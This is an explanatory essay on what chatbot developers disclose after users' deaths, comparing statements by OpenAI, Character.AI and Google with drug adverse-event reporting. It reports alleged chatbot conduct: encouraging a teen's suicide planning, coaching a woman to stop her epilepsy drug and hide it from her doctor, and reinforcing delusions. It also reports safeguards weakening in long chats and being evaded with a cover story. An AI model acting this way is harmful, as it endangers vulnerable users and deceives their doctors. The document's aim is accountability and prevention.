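# What an AI developer should disclose publicly after a user's death

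## The deaths, and what a public account is

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. People use chatbots to do homework, apply for jobs, ask about symptoms and ease loneliness. Some users have died after long or dangerous conversations with them, and relatives have sued OpenAI and other developers. After such a death, the developer usually publishes a sentence of sympathy, a post about its safety features or a reply to the lawsuit. A developer's public account is whatever it publishes about a particular death, or a group of deaths, linked to its product. Makers of medicines and medical devices have reported deaths to regulators for decades, and coroners have held inquiries for far longer. Chatbot developers have no comparable practice yet, and there is no settled view of what their accounts should contain.

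### The parts of a chatbot service

ChatGPT looks like a single product to the user, but it has several parts that can fail separately. The model is the trained program that writes each reply based on the conversation so far. The developer places written instructions before the conversation to shape the model's tone and limits, and the user normally doesn't see them. A separate program, called a classifier, scores messages for danger and can flag or block them. In human review, staff or contractors may read some of the flagged conversations. The service also stores a conversation log, which contains the user's messages and the model's replies, with times and any flags the system attached.

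Suppose a user writes something alarming and gets back a cheerful, useless answer. Training may have made the model too likely to agree, or its instructions may have pushed it towards warmth. The classifier may have missed the message, or flagged it without triggering any action, or a reviewer with a long queue may have reached it a week later. These failures look the same to the user but need very different fixes, and an outsider who knows only that "the chatbot gave dangerous advice" doesn't know which fix to ask for.

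### Suicide, medical advice, violence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in Orange County, California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025) takes the date of his death from their lawsuit. His parents say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, says in its press release *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) that over the following months he began to confide in ChatGPT about anxiety and then about suicide, and that its replies encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In their *Complaint* (2025), the parents bring seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

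Part of the family's case concerns the systems around the model. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they argue that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review. They say the company used that ability to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for talk of self-harm. They also expect to show that OpenAI's own safety team objected to the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. If they are right, some of what went wrong happened in meetings and would not appear in the log.

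Only the death and the existence of the suit are established. The rest, including the quotations from the chats, reached the public through the side that is suing. OpenAI holds the same log and would catch a lawyer who invented messages, but the suing side chose these quotations from months of conversation to win a case.

The public record of Bowen Wan's death is fuller. Wan, 31, was a software engineer from China who lived in Seattle and had severe epilepsy. New York Times reporters obtained her complete ChatGPT log, which runs from February 2023 to February 2026 and holds more than 270,000 messages, according to a Chinese-language summary of their work, 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026). She thought of the chatbot as a friend. When she asked it about cutting up her antidepressant pills without telling the prescriber, it enthusiastically said yes, according to *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached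 Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026), which draws on the same reporting. Then, in November 2025, Wan learned that Amazon was eliminating her job. She needed a new one by mid-February to stay in the United States, and she feared that lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug, was slowing her speech in English interviews.

EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes a lawsuit that parents filed on October 27, 2026, over their daughter's death. They allege that a plan from GPT-4o, starting on January 16, took her from 400 milligrams of the drug a day to nothing in about 25 days. They say ChatGPT advised her before a doctor's appointment on January 29 not to mention the plan, and praised her decision to decline a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on or about February 12 and was found on the 14th. The parents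 report that the county medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP).

The reporters' reading of the log shows how the conversation drifted, which a list of allegations can't. Early replies suggested consulting a doctor, but over several hours ChatGPT shifted to approving of her adjusting the dose herself. When she described finding herself in bed with no memory of leaving the sofa, an experience much like some of her earlier seizures, ChatGPT explained it as a sort of low-power state before sleep. The reporters counted at least 158 times that she raised worries about the taper. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) relays their finding that ChatGPT sometimes pointed her back to her doctors but mostly did not.

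Nobody has established that the taper killed her, and no court had ruled on the question when the suit became public. SUDEP is the finding a pathologist reaches when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and the examination turns up no other cause, so it fits the parents' claim without proving it. The blood evidence is good support for a narrower point, that she had all but stopped taking the drug. Her level was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14. The speed of the taper is weaker evidence than it looks. The drug's US label warns that stopping abruptly may bring more seizures and calls for a gradual reduction over at least two weeks. Her taper took 25 days, although the parents say the cuts sped up along the way. But prescribers use that guidance once they have decided that a patient should come off the drug, and KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI,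 claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) reports the parents' claim that no doctor had recommended that she stop. Her epilepsy specialist told the Times that, given her history, he would not have considered taking her off it.

Wan wrote in Chinese, and her parents also suggest that this made ChatGPT less likely to refuse her. If so, part of the fault lies in safeguards (measures meant to prevent harm, such as training, alerts and age limits) that work less well outside English, and teaching the model more about epilepsy drugs would not fix that.

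Like Wan's family, the parents of Sam Nelson blame advice about drugs for their son's death. Nelson, 19, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, and his parents sued a year later over guidance they say ChatGPT gave him on combining substances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026).

Other users have killed someone else before dying themselves. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports on a suit by the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, who blame ChatGPT for delusions that led a former tech worker into a murder-suicide. A further suit, filed in California and summarised in Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, appears to concern the same deaths. It describes delusions about brain implants and assassination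 plots and blames GPT-4o's design for intensifying them. The two deaths are facts, but the claim that the chatbot deepened the delusions is hard to test because people developed delusions of this sort long before chatbots existed. Another difficulty is that the woman was not the user. She had not agreed to any terms of service, and her heirs have no account of hers to open.

All of these cases involve GPT-4o. That may turn out to reflect a problem with that particular model, but GPT-4o was also ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, and OpenAI put the service's audience at over 800 million people a week in September 2025. Among that many people, some die every day, from all kinds of causes, and some of them will have used ChatGPT the night before. Drug regulators use the term "adverse event" for a harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it.

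### How a death becomes known

The Raines searched their son's phone for signs of what he had intended, expecting to find them in text messages or on social media, according to The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death*. Wan's parents read the ChatGPT history on her phone while settling her affairs, and then decided to sue. The wider public learned of both cases only when the families sued and newspapers reported the suits, four and a half months after Adam Raine's death and eight and a half months after Wan's.

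Police can also find the conversations, since officers looking into an unexplained death may examine the person's phone. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, sued in October 2026. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), whose lawyers represent the family, a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. The lawyers blame three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Sometimes a reporter contacts the company, and OpenAI responded to Wan's death through a spokesman's answers to the New York Times.

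The developer has the user's chat log throughout but may not know that the user has died. Wan sent her last message after eleven at night on February 11, and after that OpenAI's servers showed only that a user had stopped sending messages.

Whether a death becomes known therefore depends largely on whether relatives can unlock the phone, think to check the chatbot, and are willing to talk to a lawyer or a journalist. If the user had deleted the chats, or the family prefers not to speak, the death isn't counted. The known cases are a poor guide to how many deaths chatbots have contributed to, both because some deaths are missed and because some of the known ones might have happened anyway.

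### What sets a public account apart

An expression of sympathy is at most the start of a public account, though it is easily mistaken for a full one. When Nelson's parents sued, OpenAI expressed its sympathy and said the conversations involved an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role*. An outsider learns from this that one model is gone, but not what it wrote, whether a classifier flagged any of it, or whether anyone read the flag.

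Court filings can be far more detailed, and most of the public facts about the Raine and Wan cases come from them. But each side's lawyers pick the facts that help their client, and a judge may seal some documents. There are enough suits against OpenAI that the San Francisco court has a coordinated proceeding for them, called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. This will make the litigation more efficient, but won't necessarily make more of the evidence public.

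A confidential report to a regulator, by contrast, might contain everything, including flags and test results, but other developers and users would learn nothing from it unless the regulator published some of it.

In an independent investigation, of which a coroner's inquest is the oldest example, somebody outside the company decides which questions to ask. The obvious weakness of a public account is that the company chooses the questions and has an interest in the answers. But outsiders cannot see the instructions, the classifier's scores or the reviewers' queue without the company's help, and they cannot publish as early.

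### What the account is for

One purpose of a public account is to help others prevent similar deaths. A rival developer or a university group that knows how a conversation went wrong can test other models for the same failure. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) tried this with 18 reported cases of severe harm, including suicides and homicides. They reduced each case to what the AI did and what happened to the person, then generated 2,160 scenarios that varied age, sex and income, and simulated them as conversations with four models. Of roughly 140,000 graded replies, 37% made the situation worse.

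That percentage comes from an artificial test and can't be applied to real users. It also needs caution because GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and was one of the four models tested, and a smaller related model graded each reply without seeing the earlier conversation. Still, the researchers turned the deaths into a test that other people can run, though they had few details to work from. A pair such as "encouraged the delusion; suicide risk rose" leaves out the model version (the exact model and settings on the day), the hidden instructions, and whether any safeguard went off. Press reports seldom include those details, but the developer has them and could supply them without naming the person who died.

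Families have more intimate questions, such as what the person who died wrote on the last night and whether anyone at the company saw it. Much of this belongs in a letter or a meeting rather than on a website. Holding a company accountable requires different evidence, about who knew of a danger before release and what they decided. The Raines' claim about the safety team is of this kind, and internal documents are where to check it.

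A warning to users has to be quick and short. Someone who is cutting down a seizure drug this week with a chatbot's help needs a plain notice that the service has produced dangerous advice about stopping medicines, and that they should ring their doctor before changing a dose. That notice would help them even if half the facts were still missing, whereas a thorough analysis published in nine months would come too late.

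These purposes can conflict. Details that a grieving parent needs may endanger a stranger who reads them, and a notice published quickly enough to warn people will contain some errors. Families also ask for different things. Matthew Raine has spoken of educating other parents about the dangers, while Wan's parents are asking the court for damages and for changes to ChatGPT's safeguards on medical advice. Even a simple fact can help some readers more than others. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, the day after Wan's probable death. A user worried about encountering the same model can take some comfort from that, but a rival developer still doesn't know whether its own chatbot would draw up the same schedule, and Wan's parents still don't know whether anyone at OpenAI could have stopped it.

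## What companies have said after a death

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The company responded on X that it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" and linked to a post about new safety features. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* points out that the linked post did not mention the death.

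The features included a pop-up that pointed users to a suicide hotline when they typed certain phrases, a reminder after an hour on the app, and a revised disclaimer that the character is not a real person, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Orlando mother sues over AI platform's role in boy's death by suicide* (2024). Character.AI also promised to change its models to show under-18s less suggestive material. In Axios' *Florida mom sues Character.AI over her teen son's death* (2024), a spokesperson said the company had introduced numerous measures, including the pop-up, over the previous six months. Six months before October 2024 was April, about eight weeks after Sewell died, so he probably never had the pop-up. This is useful to know about the product he was using, but Character.AI left readers to infer it.

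The company was more open with CBS News. In *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, said that the app still gave users of every age the same experience and that stricter features for minors were coming. He also said the company's investigation had "confirmed" that the 14-year-old who died had rewritten a number of the character's replies to make them explicit, and that the most graphic ones were the boy's own. Someone at Character.AI had evidently read the log closely enough to separate his edits from the model's output. Ruoti didn't say who had done this or how many replies the boy had edited, and he reported nothing from the conversations about suicide. The only finding he gave helped the company's defence. Yet in ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, an Associated Press report from the same week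 as the lawsuit, a spokesperson said that Character.AI does not comment on pending litigation.

Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, called Character.AI's changes "baby steps", and outside testers rarely saw the new pop-up. Laurie Segall, who runs the media company Mostly Human Media, told CBS News that her team had tested the app and had not seen the pop-up as of the week before. Futurism tried several of the app's suicide-themed characters and found that the pop-up rarely appeared, even when testers explicitly stated suicidal intent. It found little change weeks later. Neither Segall nor Futurism said how many attempts they made, and Segall's team may have tested the app while the company was still rolling out the feature. But Character.AI had offered no test results of its own for comparison.

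In October 2025 the company went much further, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s the following month (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It was under pressure from lawsuits and regulators by then, so the ban doesn't prove that the 2024 measures had failed. But it does mean that the company no longer relied on them to make such conversations safe for teenagers.

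Character.AI changed its product more than it changed its public statements. In a statement about Juliana Peralta, another teenager who died by suicide, the company said it could not comment on potential litigation, according to Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide*. It added, "We take the safety of our users very seriously", which it had also written after Sewell's death.

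### What OpenAI admitted on the day the Raines sued

OpenAI disclosed more in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post it published on August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents filed their suit. It named nobody but referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI explained that it had planned to publish the post after its next major update but thought it important to share more now. In a separate one-sentence statement, it offered the Raines its condolences and said it was reviewing the filing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'*.

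Most of OpenAI's post is about what ChatGPT should do in a crisis and what the company planned to build. The valuable part is a short passage on failures. OpenAI wrote that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

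OpenAI also admitted that its systems had failed to block some content they should have blocked, usually, it said, because the classifier underestimated the content's severity. The company was adjusting the thresholds, the scores at which a block takes effect. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous messages but also more harmless ones, and OpenAI gave no figures for either. A third weakness was in recognizing distress that doesn't look like suicidal talk. If a user who hadn't slept for two nights said he was invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might miss the danger and "subtly reinforce" the belief.

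OpenAI said that when it detects a user planning to harm someone else, it sends the conversations to a small team, which may refer an imminent threat to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and it described no human review for them. If that description was complete, OpenAI had no process for staff to review messages from users like Adam, so nobody there would have read his in time, however high the classifier scored them. That would strengthen his parents' complaint that OpenAI could have flagged messages for human review. The lack of review would be a policy decision, which better training of the model could not fix.

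This statement is the most useful one for other developers because it identifies a specific failure they can test for. A safety test made of single alarming messages would miss it, but a test with hundreds of turns might catch it. OpenAI didn't say how long a conversation has to run before the safeguards weaken, how often this happens, which models are affected, or when it found out. "We have learned over time" could mean the previous month or the previous year. The timing matters to the Raines because if OpenAI knew before April 2025, it kept the product running with a known fault while their son was using it. The company also never said that this fault had played any part in Adam's death, so readers who knew about the lawsuit could see the resemblance but couldn't confirm a connection from the statement.

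The post also gave few firm dates. OpenAI said it had made GPT-5 the default model that August and gave one figure for its improvement over GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. It described most other changes as coming "soon" or as something it was "exploring". Parental controls arrived in September 2025, but a feature letting adults name a trusted person for ChatGPT to alert was still due "soon" six months later. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Raines wanted mandatory age checks, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide. Of these, OpenAI planned only parental controls, and it didn't explain why it had left out the others.

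### What OpenAI argued in court

On November 25, 2025, OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit and published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), a note on how it would handle such cases. This time it named the family and offered its "deepest sympathies". It said that as a defendant it had to respond to specific and serious allegations, and that the parents had quoted selected parts of the chats, which needed more context. It warned that its answer included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". It had given the court the transcripts under seal and limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. In an update on December 17, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

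OpenAI made its plainest claim about the cause of Adam's death in its answer to the lawsuit. In a passage that Claims Journal quotes, its lawyers wrote that a full reading of the chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". They said he had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he had turned to for help had ignored him. They also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, they also argued that he had misused the product by breaking its terms of use and disguising his intentions to get around its safety filters.

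The number of referrals suggests that ChatGPT repeatedly recognised the danger. But on more than 100 occasions over about seven months, it responded by suggesting that the boy seek help and, so far as OpenAI has told the public, took no stronger action. Without dates, nobody can tell whether the referrals became less frequent as the conversations went on, which is the failure OpenAI had described in August. The total also doesn't show whether ChatGPT followed each hotline number with a firm refusal or with the information the boy had asked for, which would have made the referral close to useless.

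Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are good evidence that ChatGPT was not the only cause of his death. They don't count for much against the claim that it made things worse, since the safeguards are meant for people who already have such thoughts. OpenAI's argument about misuse has a similar weakness. If a 16-year-old did repeatedly get past the filters by pretending to have some other purpose, that may matter a good deal to a court deciding who is liable. But it also means the filters failed to stop a teenager with a cover story, and other developers trying to prevent another death would want to know roughly what kind of story worked.

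The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else, including with Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Families and their lawyers also make causal claims, and these are just as hard to check. Bergman said that Sewell Setzer would be alive if he had not been on Character.AI. In Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), a Belgian widow made the same claim about her husband, who had been talking to a chatbot on an app called Chai. A log can show what the model wrote and how the user replied, and it can make one explanation much more plausible than another. But it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, so it can't establish either "not caused by ChatGPT" or "he would still be here."

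OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) on February 27, 2026. The California court had just brought a number of the cases together, and the families' lawyers had told it that they would file more. OpenAI repeated its four principles from November almost word for word. It asked readers to "reserve judgment" while the facts emerged in court, saying that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances, and it acknowledged that court processes can be long and sometimes opaque. It also mentioned new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, an area where it had admitted a weakness six months earlier. It published no results but promised details in the coming weeks. OpenAI didn't name any of the dead or mention GPT-4o, which it had retired from ChatGPT two weeks before.

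### Google and the Gavalas suit

In March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google over his suicide. Enterprise AI World describes the suit as the first wrongful death case over Gemini, Google's chatbot. Edelson, who also represents this family, says Gemini coached Gavalas into armed missions near an airport and then into ending his life.

In a short public statement, Google sent its sympathies to the family by name, said it was reviewing the claims and described the safeguards it builds with mental health professionals. It wrote that its models generally do well in such conversations, "but unfortunately AI models are not perfect." Its only comments on the case itself were that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had "referred the individual to a crisis hotline many times."

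The family disputes this. In their complaint, quoted in Fortune (2026), they say that "no self-harm detection was triggered" when Gavalas needed protection. According to a summary on AI Law Wiki, they also allege that his account set off 38 "sensitive query" flags about self-harm and violence and that Google never intervened. Both allegations could be true, since a system can record a flag without doing anything the user would notice. Google's claim about hotline referrals is harder to reconcile with the family's account, because Enterprise AI World reports an allegation that Gemini made none. Google could have settled the point by giving the number and dates of the referrals in its log instead of saying "many times."

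Unlike most of the other statements, Google's included evidence about its safeguards. According to Fortune, it linked to an evaluation in which Gemini 3, then Google's latest model, was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm. But Google did not say which version Gavalas had used. If he used an older one, the result is reassuring for current users but has no bearing on his death. If he used Gemini 3, the result is more worrying, because a user died after using a model that passed every critical test.

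A Google spokesperson also told reporters that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play, which the company's written statement does not mention. Without further explanation, the remark sounds more like an excuse, but it could have led to a useful account of what went wrong. Chatbots write fiction on request, including dialogue for villains, so a system that treats a conversation as a story may allow things it would otherwise stop. If that happened here, Gemini failed to detect when the user had stopped pretending, and other developers could test for the same failure.

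Google later announced changes to how Gemini handles mental health. According to the Miami Herald, it said it had trained the chatbot to avoid confirming false beliefs and to gently separate subjective experience from objective fact. It also pledged $30 million over three years to crisis hotlines. According to AI Law Wiki, Google said the donation was unrelated to the lawsuit. Whatever prompted it, the training on false beliefs closely fits the family's allegations. Edelson replied by reminding reporters that Google's official response on the day of the suit was that AI models are not perfect.

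### Altman's answer about Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide on February 4, 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT but not in her parents, her best friend or her therapist, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, found hundreds of pages of conversations, in which ChatGPT had helped edit Rottenberg's suicide note. When Reiley first wrote about this in 2025, an OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was developing automated tools, according to The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*.

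In October 2026 Mark Guiducci, the editor of *Vanity Fair*, raised the case in an interview with Sam Altman. An OpenAI publicist interrupted to say, "I'd like to move on", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Publicist Tells Journalist to 'Move On' When Sam Altman Is Asked* (2026). Altman answered anyway, calling these some of the hardest questions facing anyone developing the technology. He said OpenAI relies on expert opinion as much as it can, "but experts also aren't sure what to do." He also declined to release private conversations to researchers without the users' consent.

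Reiley replied in an essay for the same magazine. Giacomazzo quotes the essay's main points in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Reiley found the privacy argument "a little rich" from an industry that relies on personal information. She called the remark about experts "either disingenuous or misinformed", because researchers have been saying loudly that they need user data and chatbot conversations for their work.

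Altman and Reiley disagree less about the experts than it seems. Researchers want the conversations because they don't yet know what to do, so Altman's doubt about them is a reason to grant the request. His point about consent is more serious, since people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and many would be appalled to have strangers read them after their death. But if only the user can consent, nobody can do so after the user dies, and in this case the next of kin already has the conversations and is asking OpenAI to open such records to research.

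Giacomazzo reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the magazine that the company builds its safeguards to spot distress, deal safely with harmful requests and point people to help offline. Twenty months after Rottenberg's death, OpenAI still hadn't said whether any of these safeguards had worked in her case.

### The statements side by side

The table applies the same seven questions to each statement. The entry for November 2025 combines OpenAI's note with press reports of its court answer.

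| Statement | Acknowledges the death? | Gives the model version? | Says which safeguards fired? | Names a cause? | Dates the changes? | Offers evidence that they work? | Says who investigated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI on Sewell Setzer, October 2024 | Yes, as "one of our users" | No | No | No, but says the user wrote the most explicit replies | Loosely: "past six months" | No | "Our investigation", with no names or method |
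| OpenAI, August 2025 | Only "recent cases"; separate condolence to the Raines | No | No; describes general weaknesses | No | A few; most are "soon" | One figure, for GPT-5 against GPT-4o | No |
| OpenAI on Adam Raine, November 2025 | Yes, by name | None reported | More than 100 referrals to help | Denies that ChatGPT was the cause | No | No | Its lawyers cite a "full reading" of the chats |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | In general terms | No | No | No; asks readers to reserve judgement | One: parental controls, September 2025 | No | Leaves the facts to the courts |
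| Google on Jonathan Gavalas, March 2026 | Yes, by name | No | Hotline referrals, "many times" | No; a spokesperson mentions role-play | No | A test of Gemini 3 | Says it is reviewing the claims |
| OpenAI on Sophie Rottenberg, October 2026 | Yes, with sympathy | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The scoring is harsh on some of these texts. A condolence on the day of a lawsuit can't be an investigation, and OpenAI does better if a reader counts everything it published over fourteen months. Still, the only safeguard in the safeguards column that companies reported in operation was the referral to a hotline, which a family with access to the account can count in the chat. No company reported what its classifier or its reviewers did in a particular case.

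Companies have said even less about model versions, although the version would be the easiest detail to disclose because its name reveals nothing about the person who died. OpenAI came closest to naming one when it referred to an older version after Sam Nelson's overdose.

### The reasons for saying little

The companies' main reason for restraint is the lawsuits. Character.AI declined to comment on pending litigation and, in Juliana Peralta's case, on litigation that had not yet begun. OpenAI blamed "strict legal rules" for some of the opacity and said it takes time to collect the facts and present them properly. These reasons have some merit, because a hasty account may be wrong and opposing lawyers will search it for admissions.

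OpenAI's own conduct shows that this reason has limits, though. On the day the Raines sued, it told the public that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations and that its classifier underrates some dangerous content. Both statements would help lawyers for any bereaved family. Perhaps OpenAI felt able to publish them because it had not tied them to a particular death. If so, a company being sued can say more about faults in its product than about what happened to one user, and it could describe those faults in far more detail than OpenAI did.

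Privacy is the other reason, and a strong one, for keeping transcripts off a website. But the companies applied it unevenly. OpenAI withheld Adam Raine's transcripts from the public while stating in a court filing that he had had suicidal thoughts for years. Character.AI would not discuss the litigation, yet told a television network that a boy who had died had written sexually explicit messages. Both companies were answering accusations from families who had already quoted the chats in public, and a defendant has to be able to reply. Even so, both companies disclosed private facts about users that helped their own side.

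## How side effects of medicines are reported

Drug companies have the same reasons to keep quiet as chatbot developers. Families sue them, and what they know about a patient's death is private. They have to report it anyway. In the United States they report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under a rule that dates from 1985. The current text is in *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Regulators in several regions also share a guideline, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025). It took effect in the European Union on March 18, 2026.

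### Four facts and fifteen days

A case report is a structured record of one adverse event in one person. Under the guideline, it needs at least a patient, a reporter, a suspect product and an event. These requirements are easy to meet. An age group or a sex is enough to make the patient "identifiable", because the aim is only to establish that the person exists. The reporter can be a doctor, a relative or a lawyer, and can stay anonymous. A username alone is not enough. An outcome such as "died" is also not enough on its own, unless local rules say otherwise. An email from a mother saying that her teenage son died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot would therefore make a case, but a chatbot account that stops being used would not.

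How fast the company must report an event depends on whether it is serious and whether it is unexpected. Serious events include death, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect, and events such as convulsions that may need treatment to prevent something worse. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form of it, regardless of whether the company's scientists anticipated it. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue still counts as unexpected.

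When an event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it as soon as possible and within 15 calendar days. The 15 days start when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has the four facts. The company must then investigate and send a follow-up within 15 days of learning anything new. If it can't get more information, it keeps a record of its attempts. Other events go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annual.

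OpenAI has said, correctly, that collecting the facts about a death takes time. The drug rules allow for this by letting a company file a first report with few details. They also treat what a company learns from a lawsuit or a newspaper much like any other report. The Raines' complaint of August 26, 2025 contained all four required facts, so if ChatGPT had been a medicine, OpenAI would have had to file a first report by September 10. Its fullest response was its court answer of November 25, which its lawyers wrote to defend the company.

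Bowen Wan's death may fall under the drug rules, because the American definition of a reportable event includes harm from withdrawing from a drug. If the manufacturer of her lamotrigine read about her death, it would have to review the case and, if it had the four facts required for a report, submit one. The rule places no duty on OpenAI, whose chatbot, her parents say, drew up her withdrawal schedule.

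### Reporting without admitting fault

A drug company can't hold back a report because it believes the drug was not to blame. The American definition covers any adverse event "whether or not considered drug related". Under the guideline, when a patient or doctor volunteers a report, the company must assume that they suspect the drug, even if they never mentioned a cause. Reports from organised studies are the only ones for which somebody must first judge that the drug could reasonably have caused the event.

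In return, the company gets a no-admission clause, under which it "need not admit, and may deny" that its report concedes that the drug caused or contributed to the harm. The clause also covers any release of the report by the FDA. It removes the worry that reporting a death means conceding the case, but it doesn't stop a family from suing or a court from reading the report. A chatbot developer could add the same sentence to a public account of a death, but a disclaimer in a blog post doesn't have the force of a regulation.

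The guideline also requires companies to separate facts from opinions. Staff must preserve the reporter's description and avoid inferences, and any evaluation by the company goes in a separate field. The narrative should ideally follow the patient's experience in chronological order, with test results and their normal ranges. In this format, OpenAI's court answer would list the 100-odd referrals to help in sequence, so a reader could see whether they became rarer. Its statement that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death would go in the field for the company's evaluation, so readers would know it was OpenAI's opinion.

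### What the public can see

The FDA has been processing about 6 million reports a year, covering everything it regulates. On March 11, 2026, it launched a single public search tool, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports as they come in instead of every quarter. The public data leaves out the narratives because they may contain details that identify somebody and staff have to check them first, according to the FDA's *Instructions for Requesting Individual Case Reports*. Anyone can request a redacted copy under freedom-of-information law, perhaps for a fee. The agency suggests allowing 15 minutes of processing per case, which would add up to 1.5 million hours a year if every report were redacted.

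*The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, from the Association of Immunization Managers, warns that users may draw misleading conclusions from vaccine reports that include little narrative or outcome detail.

The EU's database, EudraVigilance, has several levels of access. National medicines regulators see everything and the public sees a restricted set, according to EMA's *Access to EudraVigilance data*. EMA's *EudraVigilance* (2026), the manual for the public website, says visitors can open a form for each case that shows the patient's sex and age band (such as 12–17), the drug and dose, the reaction and how it ended. The form gives the location only as inside or outside the European Economic Area. The charts by country leave out any country with three or fewer cases.

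The worldwide number assigned to a case can help identify the patient, because many organisations include a country code in it. EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on access to EudraVigilance data* (2019) explains that the public site shows a meaningless code instead for this reason. EMA kept that rule when it revised the policy in 2025.

These precautions are sensible, but they remove most of the information another chatbot developer would need. An entry reading "male, 12–17, outside the EEA, suicide, fatal" contains nothing anyone could test. Such entries can be enough for medicines because regulators read the full reports and can order changes. Chatbots have no equivalent of the FDA's reviewers, so a developer's public account would need a redacted narrative to be of much use.

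### Judging a single case

A reviewer of a case report has to ask whether the drug could have caused the event. Under the guideline, reviewers should check the timing, the diagnosis and whether anyone considered other causes. The American report also has fields for whether the event eased when the patient stopped the drug or took less, and whether it returned when they started again. A rash that clears up within days of stopping the pills and comes back with the next course is strong evidence that the drug caused it, even from one patient.

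Reviewers use causality scales to judge how likely it is that a drug caused an event. The Naranjo scale, which Canadian researchers published in 1981, has ten questions. A case gains two points if the event came after the drug was taken, one if it eased when the drug was stopped, and two if it returned when the drug was restarted. It gains two more if nothing else could explain the event, and loses one if something else could. A score of nine or more means "definite", five to eight "probable", one to four "possible", and zero or less "doubtful". On the World Health Organization's scale, reviewers choose a label instead of adding up points. The labels range from "certain" to "unlikely", with two more for reports that contain too little information.

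On this scale, a suicide that followed months of chatbot use gets two points because the death came after the conversations and one because the death certificate confirms it, and loses one because other things could explain it. The questions about stopping and restarting can't be answered after a death. The total is two, or "possible". But the death of a student who had used the chatbot only for algebra would get the same score as that of a student whose chatbot had talked him out of confiding in his mother, because none of the scale's questions is about what the product said. A developer would do better to publish its answers about timing and other causes than a score.

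### Looking for patterns

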